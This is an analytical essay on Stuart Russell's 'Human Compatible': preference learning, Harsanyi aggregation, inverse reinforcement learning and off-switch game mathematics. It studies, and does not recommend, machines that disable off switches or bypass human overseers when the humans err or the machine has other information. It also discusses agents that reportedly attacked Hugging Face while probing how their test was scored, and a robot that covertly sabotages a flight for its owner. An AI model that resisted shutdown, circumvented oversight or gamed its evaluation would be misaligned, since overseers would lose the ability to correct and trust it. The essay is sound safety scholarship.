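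Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12, a small shift. About 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other.

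These results support Russell's claim that a feed can change what people think while keeping them more engaged, and that the change can outlast the feed. They are much weaker evidence for his explanation. The researchers didn't measure whether users became more predictable, and the algorithm showed people more conservative posts, which could have persuaded them without any software learning that persuasion increases engagement. The results also come from one platform during one summer.

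Two other experiments cast doubt on whether extremism increases engagement at all. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days to show them more or fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. This changed how participants felt about the other party but made no significant difference to how often they reposted or favourited posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared the default feed with five alternatives among 9,386 social media users and concluded that a feed can reduce polarisation without sacrificing engagement. If hostility doesn't increase engagement, software that maximises engagement is unlikely to promote it. However, reposts don't measure clicks, and ten days may be too short for changes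 in users to increase their engagement.

The experiments support the claim that ranking affects people's politics, but nobody has yet shown that feeds make people extreme because extreme people are easier to predict. Russell's argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on this example. A machine with the objective of fetching coffee would prevent people from switching it off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

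### Whether someone has to build in the drive to survive

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, thinks machines will be dangerous in this way only if people make them so. "There is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts," he says, and he can't see why anyone would want to build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He suggests that a machine might just as well develop along female lines, able to solve any problem but with no wish to dominate anyone.

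Russell replies that it makes no difference whether people build these desires in, because the machine will have them anyway as subgoals of whatever objective it has. LeCun is right about instincts, but a subgoal is different from an instinct. An animal tries to stay alive even when its life serves no further purpose, whereas a machine that could best deliver the coffee by destroying itself would do so. This is mildly encouraging, because correcting the objective would also remove the machine's reason to resist, though an engineer would have to do it before the machine was able to stop her.

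Leaving out objectives altogether doesn't help. A machine with no objective has no reason to prefer one outcome to another, even a human paradise to a planet covered in paper clips, so its actions might as well be random. Russell notes that the planet of paper clips might suit an iron-eating bacterium very well (p. 166).

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Some people hope that an intelligent enough machine would discover the right goals for itself, but the thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee this. In Russell's example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by seventeen. Russell traces the idea to David Hume, who held that nobody can deduce what ought to be done from facts about the world. For example, you can't work out from a chessboard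 and its pieces that the aim is checkmate, because people can use the same set for games with other aims.

Pinker's better objection is that working out what a speaker means is itself part of intelligence. He finds it inconceivable that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains "yet so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of ..." The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds that real intelligence would not pursue a goal so literally. If she is right, a machine that gave everyone tumours would not be superintelligent.

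This objection is persuasive about requests, since someone who orders coffee from a machine that understands English can reasonably expect it to know that she doesn't want anyone hurt on the way. But in the standard model an objective is a quantity the machine is built to increase, not a request for it to interpret. Russell therefore answers Brooks that the machine may fully understand the problems it causes and still treat them as "none of its concern" (p. 168). Con men often understand exactly what their victims want without caring about it. To rescue the objection, Mitchell or Pinker would have to show that a machine that understood people's wishes well enough would also come to care about them.

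An incident in July 2026 bears on this disagreement. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that agents it was testing for hacking ability were likely responsible. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported the same month in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

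If METR is right about the motive, the agents attacked a company as a means to something else, much as Russell predicted. Agents skilled enough to do that could probably have worked out that nobody wanted them to, which makes it harder to believe that greater intelligence will bring better judgment about what people mean. But the motive METR describes concerns gaining information rather than staying switched on, so the incident is much weaker evidence that machines will resist being turned off. One incident also can't show how common such behaviour would be. Since engineers train agents like these instead of writing down a complete objective for them, investigators have to infer from behaviour what the agents were pursuing.

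Pinker also trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious risk, and concludes that drawing attention to AI's risks is counterproductive. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people drawing attention to risks, and that the culture Pinker admires has produced Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Russell does think that Brooks and Pinker have noticed something important (p. 169). A machine that changed the colour of the sky as a side effect of some other project, and ignored everyone's dismay, would seem stupid to us. He thinks this is because people care about what others want and know that their knowledge of it is incomplete. He proposes to build both traits into machines.

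## What the three principles mean by human preferences

Russell condenses his proposal for safer machines into three principles (p. 173), which he repeats in his article *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. A machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

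He wrote them to guide researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to look up and obey.

A machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences has no interests of its own. It may still protect itself, because a broken machine can't help anyone or because its owner would have to pay for repairs, but it places no value on its own existence. If it is also uncertain about what people prefer, it can treat a person screaming at it to stop as evidence that its plan is bad, whereas a machine sure of its objective would learn nothing from the screaming because it has already worked out that its plan is best.

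Uncertainty would achieve little if the machine could never reduce it. As Russell points out in the article, such a machine could average over everything people might want and maximise the average, which amounts to a fixed objective again. The machine can instead learn from human behaviour, which includes requests, books, films and even the way people arrange their houses. For example, they put vases in the middle of tables because they don't want them to fall off. Tying preferences to behaviour also gives the word "preference" a definite meaning. If a preference would make no difference to any choice a person makes or might make, Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say that she has it (p. 177).

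### Two films of a future life

Russell defines a preference through a choice between two films, each showing a life you might lead from now on in enough detail to amount to living it. He claims that after watching both, you could say which life you prefer, or that you don't mind (p. 26). He uses whole lives because ordinary choices are too vague. A school leaver choosing between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner may hesitate because she doesn't know what it is like to breathe coal dust, or whether the local mine will close (p. 236). She might have a clear preference if she could see both lives in full.

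On page 173, Russell says that preferences cover everything a person might care about, "arbitrarily far into the future." The phrase describes how far ahead the preferences of someone alive today can extend. Suppose a woman of 70 wants the river in her village to be clean in 2200. The machine has to count her preference now, even though nobody who will swim in the river then has been born. The definition leaves open whether those swimmers have a claim of their own.

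The films don't capture her preference well, because a film of her own life ends when she dies. Two such films could be identical even though the river is clean in one future and poisoned in the other. To distinguish the two futures, the films would have to continue after her death and show her things she will never experience. Russell evidently intends something like this, since he writes that people's preferences extend to the lives of their grandchildren and of others "living now or in the future" (p. 26).

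A person may also rank an experience differently while living through it and when looking back. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had people hold a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. When he asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one. Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a remembered experience mostly by its worst and last moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Russell replies that no law requires people to rank experiences by adding up their moments (p. 239). That is a fair defence of the people who chose the longer trial, but it leaves open which ranking a machine should follow when the two conflict.

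Some preferences are inconsistent. Someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage will always want a different pizza from the one in front of her. A robot can still help by serving any of them, if she likes all three better than no pizza. Russell needs far less than a complete ranking of lives to argue that machines shouldn't destroy us. He writes that it is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in great detail (p. 26). Most objections to his definition don't refute this weaker claim.

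### Why Russell doesn't say "values"

Many researchers speak of aligning machines with human values, but Russell avoids the word because in ordinary speech values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. He means only how desirable something is to someone, "from pizza to paradise" (p. 178). When he talks about values, people also ask whose he intends to install, and he answers that he would install nobody's. A machine would learn to predict what each person wants without coming to want it too. A robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat there, but would cook it for the neighbours if its owner lent it to them. A robot that watched a corrupt official take bribes to pay for his children's education would learn how much he wants them educated and look for a way to help without harming anyone.

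Russell also says that "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma" (p. 178). A dilemma has good arguments on both sides, and he evidently thinks there are no good ones for extinction. He adds that machines could get most real dilemmas wrong without a catastrophic effect on humanity. If so, engineers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle ethics before making machines safe.

Russell gives no argument that survival is good. He hardly needs one if extinction means killing everyone, because almost everyone would prefer to live. But in an endnote he mentions antinatalists, who think it wrong for people to have children, partly because to live is to suffer (p. 315). They argue against humanity continuing, though not for letting machines kill people. "Survival" covers both the survival of people now alive and the continuation of the species, and only the value of the first is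 beyond serious dispute.

### One machine and many people

The simplest way to handle conflicts between people is to have each machine serve only its owner, but then a machine whose owner doesn't care about others may harm them. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, whose owner, Harriet, has a meeting with the secretary-general that clashes with her wedding anniversary. Robbie solves the problem by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane (p. 215). If Harriet cared about other people, Robbie would never do this, because her preferences would include sparing them. If she doesn't care, rules won't help much. Making her legally liable for Robbie's actions only gives him a reason to make them undetectable, and he will also find countless legal ways to benefit her at others' expense.

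So Russell wants machines to consider everyone's preferences, and he turns to the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi's principle of *preference autonomy* holds that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. His *social aggregation theorem* concerns how to combine what different people want. Suppose that each person in a population ranks outcomes, including gambles, consistently enough for a number, called a *utility*, to represent how much she wants each one. Suppose the machine ranks them consistently too, and that whenever everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, so is the machine. Harsanyi proved that the machine must then be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities:

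W = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility and k₁ is the weight the machine gives it. Roughly, the indifference condition means W can depend only on people's utilities. The utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, so an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 5, and this has to hold for the machine as well as for each person. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities meets this requirement for every gamble.

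Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. The loyal Robbie satisfies it with a weight of one for Harriet and zero for everybody else. To get equal weights, Harsanyi added the argument that an impersonal agent should use them. The proof also takes the population as given, so it can't determine who belongs in it.

It also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the future. Russell imagines two children who don't. Alice expects rain and wants to see a film, while Bob expects sun and wants to go to the beach. Robbie can please both by promising the film if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, but this promise favours whoever turns out to be right. If Alice gave rain a probability of 0.9, Bob gave it 0.1, and Robbie began by weighting them equally, then once it rains her wishes count nine times as much as his. Russell admits that weighting people this way sounds inegalitarian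 (p. 221).

Adding people's utilities also requires a common scale. If Alice would accept a pinprick in exchange for a lollipop, they might be worth −1 and +1 to her, or −1,000 and +1,000, and she would behave the same either way. The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow concluded that nobody can compare utilities between people. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that even if we could, we would have to give everything to a *utility monster*, someone who enjoys things far more intensely than the rest of us. Russell suspects that people's scales do differ, but usually not by very large factors. He suggests that machines could start from broad assumptions and refine them with observations of behaviour, findings from neuroscience, or a common measure such as time. If Alice would wait five extra minutes in an airport to avoid a pinprick and Bob would wait an hour, that is some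 evidence that the pinprick bothers him more, though he may just mind waiting less.

People also care about one another. Russell divides each person's utility into her own well-being, such as her food, warmth and safety, and a share of other people's (p. 228). The share is the *caring factor*. If *w* stands for well-being and C_AB is how much Alice cares about Bob, then:

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA × w_A

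Suppose Alice is completely selfish, so C_AB is 0, while Bob cares half as much about her well-being as about his own, so C_BA is 0.5. A machine that adds up their utilities will maximise 1.5w_A + w_B. Alice's well-being counts for more because two people want it. Say the machine has 100 units of goods to share out, and each person's well-being is the square root of the number of units they get, so each extra unit helps less. The best division gives Alice about 69 units and Bob about 31. Her well-being is then 8.3 and his is 5.5, but his utility is 9.7 because he also takes pleasure in hers.

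So the machine gives Bob less because he is nicer. Russell expects readers to find this unfair, and replies that Bob would be at peace with it and would even resist any transfer from Alice to himself (p. 229). But in this example Bob would have no reason to resist, because moving one unit from Alice to him would raise his utility by about 0.06. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. At the best division, a tiny transfer leaves total utility unchanged, and since it makes selfish Alice worse off, it must make Bob better off. The objection therefore has more force than Russell allows, though his reply would hold if Bob had chosen the division himself.

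Concern for descendants enters the sum through the caring factor. If Alice and Bob both care about an unborn grandchild, the child's well-being counts through both their factors, even if the machine gives the child no utility term of its own.

A caring factor is negative when someone is happier because another person is worse off. Harsanyi would ignore such preferences, and Russell agrees that designers may put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" (p. 229). But malice is hard to separate from envy and pride, because in Russell's formulas all three make Alice better off when Bob does worse. If she cares about Bob with a factor of 0.5, but envy and pride each take away 0.3, her net factor is −0.1. A machine that watched her behave slightly spitefully might not discover that she also cares about him a good deal. Telling the machine to ignore spite also requires a moral judgment about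 which preferences deserve to count, and Russell's plan was to leave such judgments out of the machine.

Perfect impartiality also has a practical problem, which is that nobody would buy a perfectly impartial robot. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks for dinner, and her robot, Robbie, tells her that he is leaving for Somalia, where people need him more (p. 226). Russell concludes that a machine needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for it, but he doesn't work out how much loyalty.

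### Preferences that a machine can change

Families, friends, employers and the media shape what people want throughout their lives. Russell distinguishes discovering a preference, as when someone tastes a fruit for the first time and loves it, from changing one, as a drug might do (p. 242). After a change, it isn't obvious which preference should count. People who become seriously ill often want different treatment from what they wanted when they were well. In the Greek legend, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors onto the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later pleas.

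Russell says that his principles require machines to carry out the current preferences of the people now alive (p. 241). Taken literally, that would require the sailors to untie Ulysses as soon as he begged. It also gives machines an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose Harriet wants to become a concert pianist, which she values at 100, and has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding with Robbie's help. Robbie could instead coax her into loving television, which she could watch every evening. She values that at 2 now but would then value it at 60. By her current preferences, helping her with the piano scores 5 and the coaxing scores 2, but by the preferences she would have afterwards, the coaxing scores 60. Russell lists how to make sure that AI systems have no such incentive among the open problems of his approach.

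Judging Robbie only by Harriet's present preferences would remove his incentive to change them, but he would then have to keep serving those preferences even after hers had changed. Designers also can't forbid machines to influence preferences, since any useful robot changes its owner's life and so, probably, what she wants. Russell suggests that machines learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their preferences may change (p. 243). Someone might welcome whatever changes come from travel or solitary reflection without knowing in advance what they will be. He calls such processes *preference-neutral*, but concedes that some people would strongly disagree. A devout parent, for example, might not regard a year at a foreign university as neutral. Russell is tempted by the idea of using machines to make people more altruistic, but recommends "extreme caution" (p. 245).

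*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats this problem mathematically, modeling situations in which a system's actions can change the preferences by which people judge it. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment, and each either may permit undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical. Relying on meta-preferences doesn't obviously solve the problem, because a machine that can change what Harriet wants may also be able to change which influences she accepts.

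*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. If so, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an assistant is good, because the assistant may have taught her to want what it provides. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn what each user wants, much as Russell does, but warns that they could gradually shift those wants in ways that are commercially or politically valuable. It calls this "preference laundering," because the user's altered wishes would make the system look obedient. Both claims are about what could happen and don't measure how often it does.

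Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experimental evidence that even minimal choices in interface design can influence how people turn their private judgments into stated preferences. The paper recommends doing this deliberately, through design and training, so that people's answers better fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. This isn't the same as changing what people care about, and it may help a machine understand them. But Russell's machine learns about preferences only from behaviour, so anyone who can influence how people express their preferences can influence what it concludes.

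### Whether behaviour can reveal what people want

Even if preferences never changed, a machine would have to infer what people want from what they do, and people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a *reward function*, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all her reasoning and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict it perfectly, so further observation can't help.

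When a chess player usually wins but sometimes blunders, the sensible explanation is that he wants to win and is good but fallible. But he might instead want nothing and move the pieces out of habit. He might want to make exactly the moves he makes, blunders included, and plan perfectly. Or he might hate every move he makes and always choose what he considers worst. All four explanations predict the same games. A machine that picked the wrong one could do him enormous harm while acting to satisfy the preferences it had inferred.

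Armstrong and Mindermann argue that you can't work out what the player wants by choosing the simplest explanation that fits his behaviour, as scientists often do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once you have a program for the player's behaviour, you need very little extra code to add that he wants nothing, or that he wants exactly what he does. The sensible explanation needs more code because it has to identify which moves are blunders. Reversing both his aims and his planning makes the sensible explanation almost no longer. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. They conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation alone.

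Russell answered on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that the word "preference" loses its meaning if we suppose that Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game and was so irrational that he kept playing the best move he could find, even though this is logically possible. Similarly, if people are offered a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill and take the money, it would be daft to conclude that they prefer coal and are too stupid to take it. He proposed assuming *minimal rationality*, which means that people generally make the right choice for themselves when it is obvious. A machine could start from easy cases and work towards harder ones. He said that he and Armstrong probably differed mainly in emphasis.

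This concedes the theorem, since minimal rationality is an assumption the machine has to start with. The assumption also rules out fewer rival explanations than Russell suggests. It excludes the Kasparov who wants to lose, but not the player who wants exactly the moves he makes, because that player makes the obvious choice every time by his own standards. To recognise a blunder, the machine also has to assume something about the limits of human thinking. Russell accepts this in the book. When Lee Sedol lost at Go to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed defeat, and a machine that ignored his limitations would conclude that he wanted to lose (p. 232).

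One candidate for the assumption is *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of their limited time and brainpower. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may avoid the problem, because it lets a machine allow for mistakes and give more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a similar idea and judged it extremely difficult in practice. The difficulty is greatest for choices between whole lives, which everyone finds hard, and much smaller for catastrophes. For example, people go to such lengths to avoid suffocating that a machine with even Russell's minimal assumption should be able to infer that they want to breathe.

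### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more deeply that preferences contain too little information to represent what people value. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. If Harriet turns down a job, she may dislike the commute or think the company dishonest, and a machine would need the reason to guess how she would respond to the next offer. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or beauty, so a machine should learn those too.

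They also deny that people can always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a small bonus for moving would decide it, but she may well remain just as torn. Russell's example of the film viewer allows only for preferring one film or not minding which one she gets. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover the woman choosing where to live, since it assumes a single number for each person's view of each outcome.

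Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. This approach deals with spite more openly than Russell's does, because the standards for an assistant can exclude helping one person to hurt another. But a good assistant still has to find out what the person it is helping wants, so the problem of interpreting people's behaviour remains. People may also fail to agree on the standards, or agree on bad ones.

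Their criticism is strongest against the ambitious part of Russell's programme, in which machines weigh the preferences of eight billion people and divide the world's resources accordingly. It does little to weaken his claim about catastrophe, because the woman who can't choose between freedom and security can still prefer either to death.

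## Assistance games and what has been proved about the off switch

Russell wants to prove mathematically that machines following his three principles would be good for people. He describes the title of chapter 8 of *Human Compatible*, *Provably Beneficial AI*, as "an aspiration rather than a promise" (p. 184). The best-known results so far concern one robot, one human and a few decisions.

### The theorem Russell hopes for

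On page 187 Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would like. An engineer would specify a machine's components, how they connect to one another and to the world, how each one learns, and what internal rewards it learns from. Mathematicians would then prove that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very nearly as valuable to humans as the best behaviour possible for any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. The theorem should hold however intelligent the components become.

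Russell asks for the best possible behaviour because perfect behaviour is probably out of reach even in Go. He asks for high probability because any machine that learns can be unlucky. If a roulette ball lands on zero forty times in a row, a machine may reasonably conclude that somebody has rigged the table, but the run could have happened by chance. He admits that researchers are a long way from proving any such theorem about really intelligent machines in the real world.

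A proof about real machines also needs assumptions that are true of the real world. Structural engineers often begin by assuming that a beam is perfectly rigid. The assumption works if the real beam bends only slightly, but it can fail disastrously if huge forces squeeze the beam from both ends. Cryptographers have proved that certain protocols keep a password secret, yet an eavesdropper may still work it out from the sound of the keyboard, because the proof covers only the digital part. Russell expects similar gaps in AI. A machine that can't rewrite its own program might learn to persuade a person to do it (p. 188).

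Russell usually assumes that humans are rational, which he thinks is probably much worse than an engineer's assumption that a beam is rigid. He warns that when a proof of safety fails, researchers will be tempted to make it work by adding a convenient assumption, such as that the machine's program never changes. He says they should instead redesign the machine so that it has no incentive to change critical parts of its program. He considers a few assumptions unavoidable, because if they are false "we might as well go home." One is that the universe follows fairly discernible laws. Another is that people have roughly coherent and stable preferences about the future. This second assumption is much less safe, since a machine's actions can change what people want.

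### Learning what people want by watching them

Economists find out what people prefer by offering them choices, for example between cars with different colours and cup holders. Nobody can offer a choice between whole future lives, so a machine has to learn people's preferences from what they do over time. Russell thought of a way to do this in 1997, when he and two colleagues hoped to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. They planned to use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward, but they didn't know what reward a cockroach was pursuing. While walking downhill to the supermarket, Russell noticed how his gait changed on the uneven paving. He realised that they already had the behaviour and needed to work out the reward that explained it (p. 191). He called this *inverse reinforcement learning*.

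The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Suppose Robbie the robot assigns a 50 per cent probability to Harriet caring about getting an aisle seat. She then accepts a window seat without looking at the seat map. If a person who cared would do that one time in five, and a person who didn't would do it nine times in ten, the probability that she cares falls to about 18 per cent.

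Engineers have used inverse reinforcement learning to teach model helicopters to fly loops and spirals. Copying an expert pilot's control movements works badly because conditions vary from flight to flight. Software that works out what path the pilot is aiming for can fly that path better than the pilot, who reacts more slowly and makes small mistakes.

These inferences require a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. The most common models assume that people always choose the best option, or that they choose with some randomness but favour better options. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relationship is much more complex. They analyse how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before a machine reaches false conclusions about her preferences. Applying this analysis to a real person requires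 already knowing a good deal about what she wants.

A helpful robot also shouldn't adopt the preferences it learns as its own. Engineers can prevent this by having it treat each preference as belonging to the person. A harder problem for inverse reinforcement learning is that people behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. A surgeon operating alone has no reason to explain her cuts or describe what she would do if something went wrong, but she does both when a student is watching. A robot that assumes she is working alone can't interpret these explanations correctly.

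Russell therefore treats the human and the robot as players in a game. The human has preferences and acts on them, while the robot tries to satisfy those preferences without knowing at first what they are. He calls this an *assistance game*. Some papers use an earlier name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

### The paperclip game

In Russell's first example, Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. To Harriet, a paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar. Robbie doesn't know how that dollar divides between them, and he considers every division equally likely.

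Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10, because one of each is worth only $1.00. But Robbie would take two staples as a sign that she strongly prefers staples and would make 90 more, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, she gives up ten cents of her own output but shows Robbie that her preference is not strong, and he makes 50 of each, worth $50.00. Her total is then $51.00, compared with $50.60 if she starts with two staples.

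The same calculation shows when she should send each signal. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, which are worth more than $51.00 only if each is worth more than about 55.4 cents. So she makes one paperclip and one staple when she values a paperclip at 44.6 to 55.4 cents. Nobody has to program the meaning of these signals into the players, because it follows from each of them doing the best they can given what the other does.

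Russell writes that Robbie then acts just as he would if he knew Harriet's preferences exactly (p. 196), which is very nearly true. But just below the 44.6-cent cutoff, Robbie makes 90 staples when 50 paperclips and 50 staples would be worth up to 11 cents more.

The game has at least two equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone, although Russell says it has only one. In the one he overlooks, the code is reversed, so Harriet makes two paperclips when she strongly prefers staples, and Robbie responds with 90 staples. If a paperclip is worth 20 cents to her and a staple 80 cents, she gets $73.60 with the ordinary code and $72.40 with the reversed one. But if she uses the ordinary code while Robbie expects the reversed one, he responds to her two staples with 90 paperclips, and she gets only $19.60. Robbie is therefore guaranteed to serve her well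 only if they also use the same code. Hardly anyone would adopt the reversed code for paperclips, but it is easier to imagine a machine misreading a subtler signal, such as politeness or silence.

### Why Robbie leaves the off switch alone

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) uses a second small game to study whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

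In the book's version, Robbie is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. Let U be what the booking is worth to her after she has paid for it. Robbie doesn't know U, and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. He can book the hotel at once, switch himself off, or explain the plan and wait while she either lets him go ahead or switches him off. If Harriet knows what she wants and acts on it, she will let him go ahead when U is positive and stop him when it is negative. The three choices are worth, on average:

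Act now: E[U]

Switch himself off: 0

Defer to Harriet: E[max(U, 0)]

Here E stands for the average over everything Robbie thinks possible, and max(U, 0) is the larger of U and zero. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero, its average is at least zero and at least the average of U. Deferring is therefore never worse than either of the other choices, and it is strictly better than both if Robbie thinks U could be either positive or negative.

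Given Robbie's beliefs about the hotel, acting now is worth 10 on average, the midpoint between −40 and 60. If he defers, there is a 40 per cent chance that Harriet will stop him, which is worth 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she will let him go ahead, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. It is worth 8 more than acting now because Harriet prevents the bad bookings, which have a 40 per cent probability and an average value of −20.

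If the range were −60 to 40, Robbie would expect the booking to do harm, and he would drop the plan if he couldn't defer to Harriet. Deferring would still be worth 8, because she might like the hotel.

Robbie defers to Harriet because she knows something he needs to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with a bolt of lightning that might also switch him off. Lightning is no more likely to strike when the plan is bad, so he would learn nothing from a strike and would have no reason to allow one.

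The game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, since both bypass the human. In practice they are very different, because a robot that books a hotel without asking can still let its owner switch it off a minute later. The proof shows that a robot in Robbie's position has a reason to consult Harriet before acting, and that this reason also counts against disabling the switch. But a later result showing that some robot wouldn't consult her doesn't imply that the robot would resist being switched off.

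### When Harriet makes mistakes

Suppose that Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. She then stops some good bookings and lets some bad ones through, so deferring is worth:

0.6 × 30 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 18 − 26e

Acting at once is still worth 10, so deferring is worse when e is greater than 8/26, or about 0.31. Robbie should therefore still defer to Harriet if she is wrong a quarter of the time, but not if she is wrong a third of the time.

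Russell accepts this consequence. In his example, a self-driving car with a naughty two-year-old on board shouldn't let the child switch it off in the middle of a freeway (p. 200). Most people would agree, but a machine far more intelligent than people might judge an ordinary adult's decisions about a power grid to be no better than a toddler's decisions about a freeway. If the machine is right, taking control away from the adult might serve the adult's own preferences.

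People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who does the same. With one setting of their formula, Harriet would let through a booking worth −5 to her about 38 per cent of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2 per cent of the time. Given Robbie's beliefs about the hotel, she would be wrong in about 14 per cent of cases, and deferring to her would be worth about 16.5. If her error rate were the same 14 per cent whatever the stakes, deferring would be worth only 14.4. This helps Russell's case for an off switch as protection against catastrophe, provided that people can recognise the catastrophe coming.

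In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have, and let the human's error rate differ between good and bad plans. In the hotel example, each percentage point of good bookings that Harriet wrongly stops lowers the expected value of asking her by 0.18, while each percentage point of bad ones that she lets through lowers it by 0.08. If she never approves a bad booking but stops 45 per cent of the good ones, Robbie does slightly better by not asking her. If she approves everything, asking her is worth exactly as much as acting without asking. So Harriet's excessive caution gives Robbie more reason to bypass her than carelessness would, which is worrying for anyone hoping that cautious people will supervise powerful machines.

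Harriet can be rational and still make mistakes because she lacks information. If Robbie knows that her usual hotel has closed and she doesn't, she may reasonably turn down a booking she would have wanted had she known. To him, this looks like any other error. The original proof assumes that she knows everything relevant to the plan's value. If each of them sees only part of the situation, Robbie could have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational Harriet, unless he can tell her what he knows and she can believe him.

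In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, Robbie can learn what Harriet wants only from her use of the switch. They present this as an important limitation of their model, because if Robbie had another source of information, he might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. Suppose Harriet's diary would tell him exactly how much she would like the hotel. Disabling the switch and reading the diary would be worth 18, whereas deferring to a Harriet who sometimes errs is worth 18 − 26e. The limitation seems especially serious for an intelligent machine, which would probably have many sources of information about the people it serves.

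### When Robbie has learned enough to stop asking

Robbie defers because he is uncertain, and watching Harriet makes him less uncertain. The table shows what happens if his beliefs about the hotel narrow while the average stays at 10. The last column gives the error rate above which he does better by acting without asking.

| Values of U that Robbie thinks possible | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring | Highest error rate at which he should defer |
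|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 20% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

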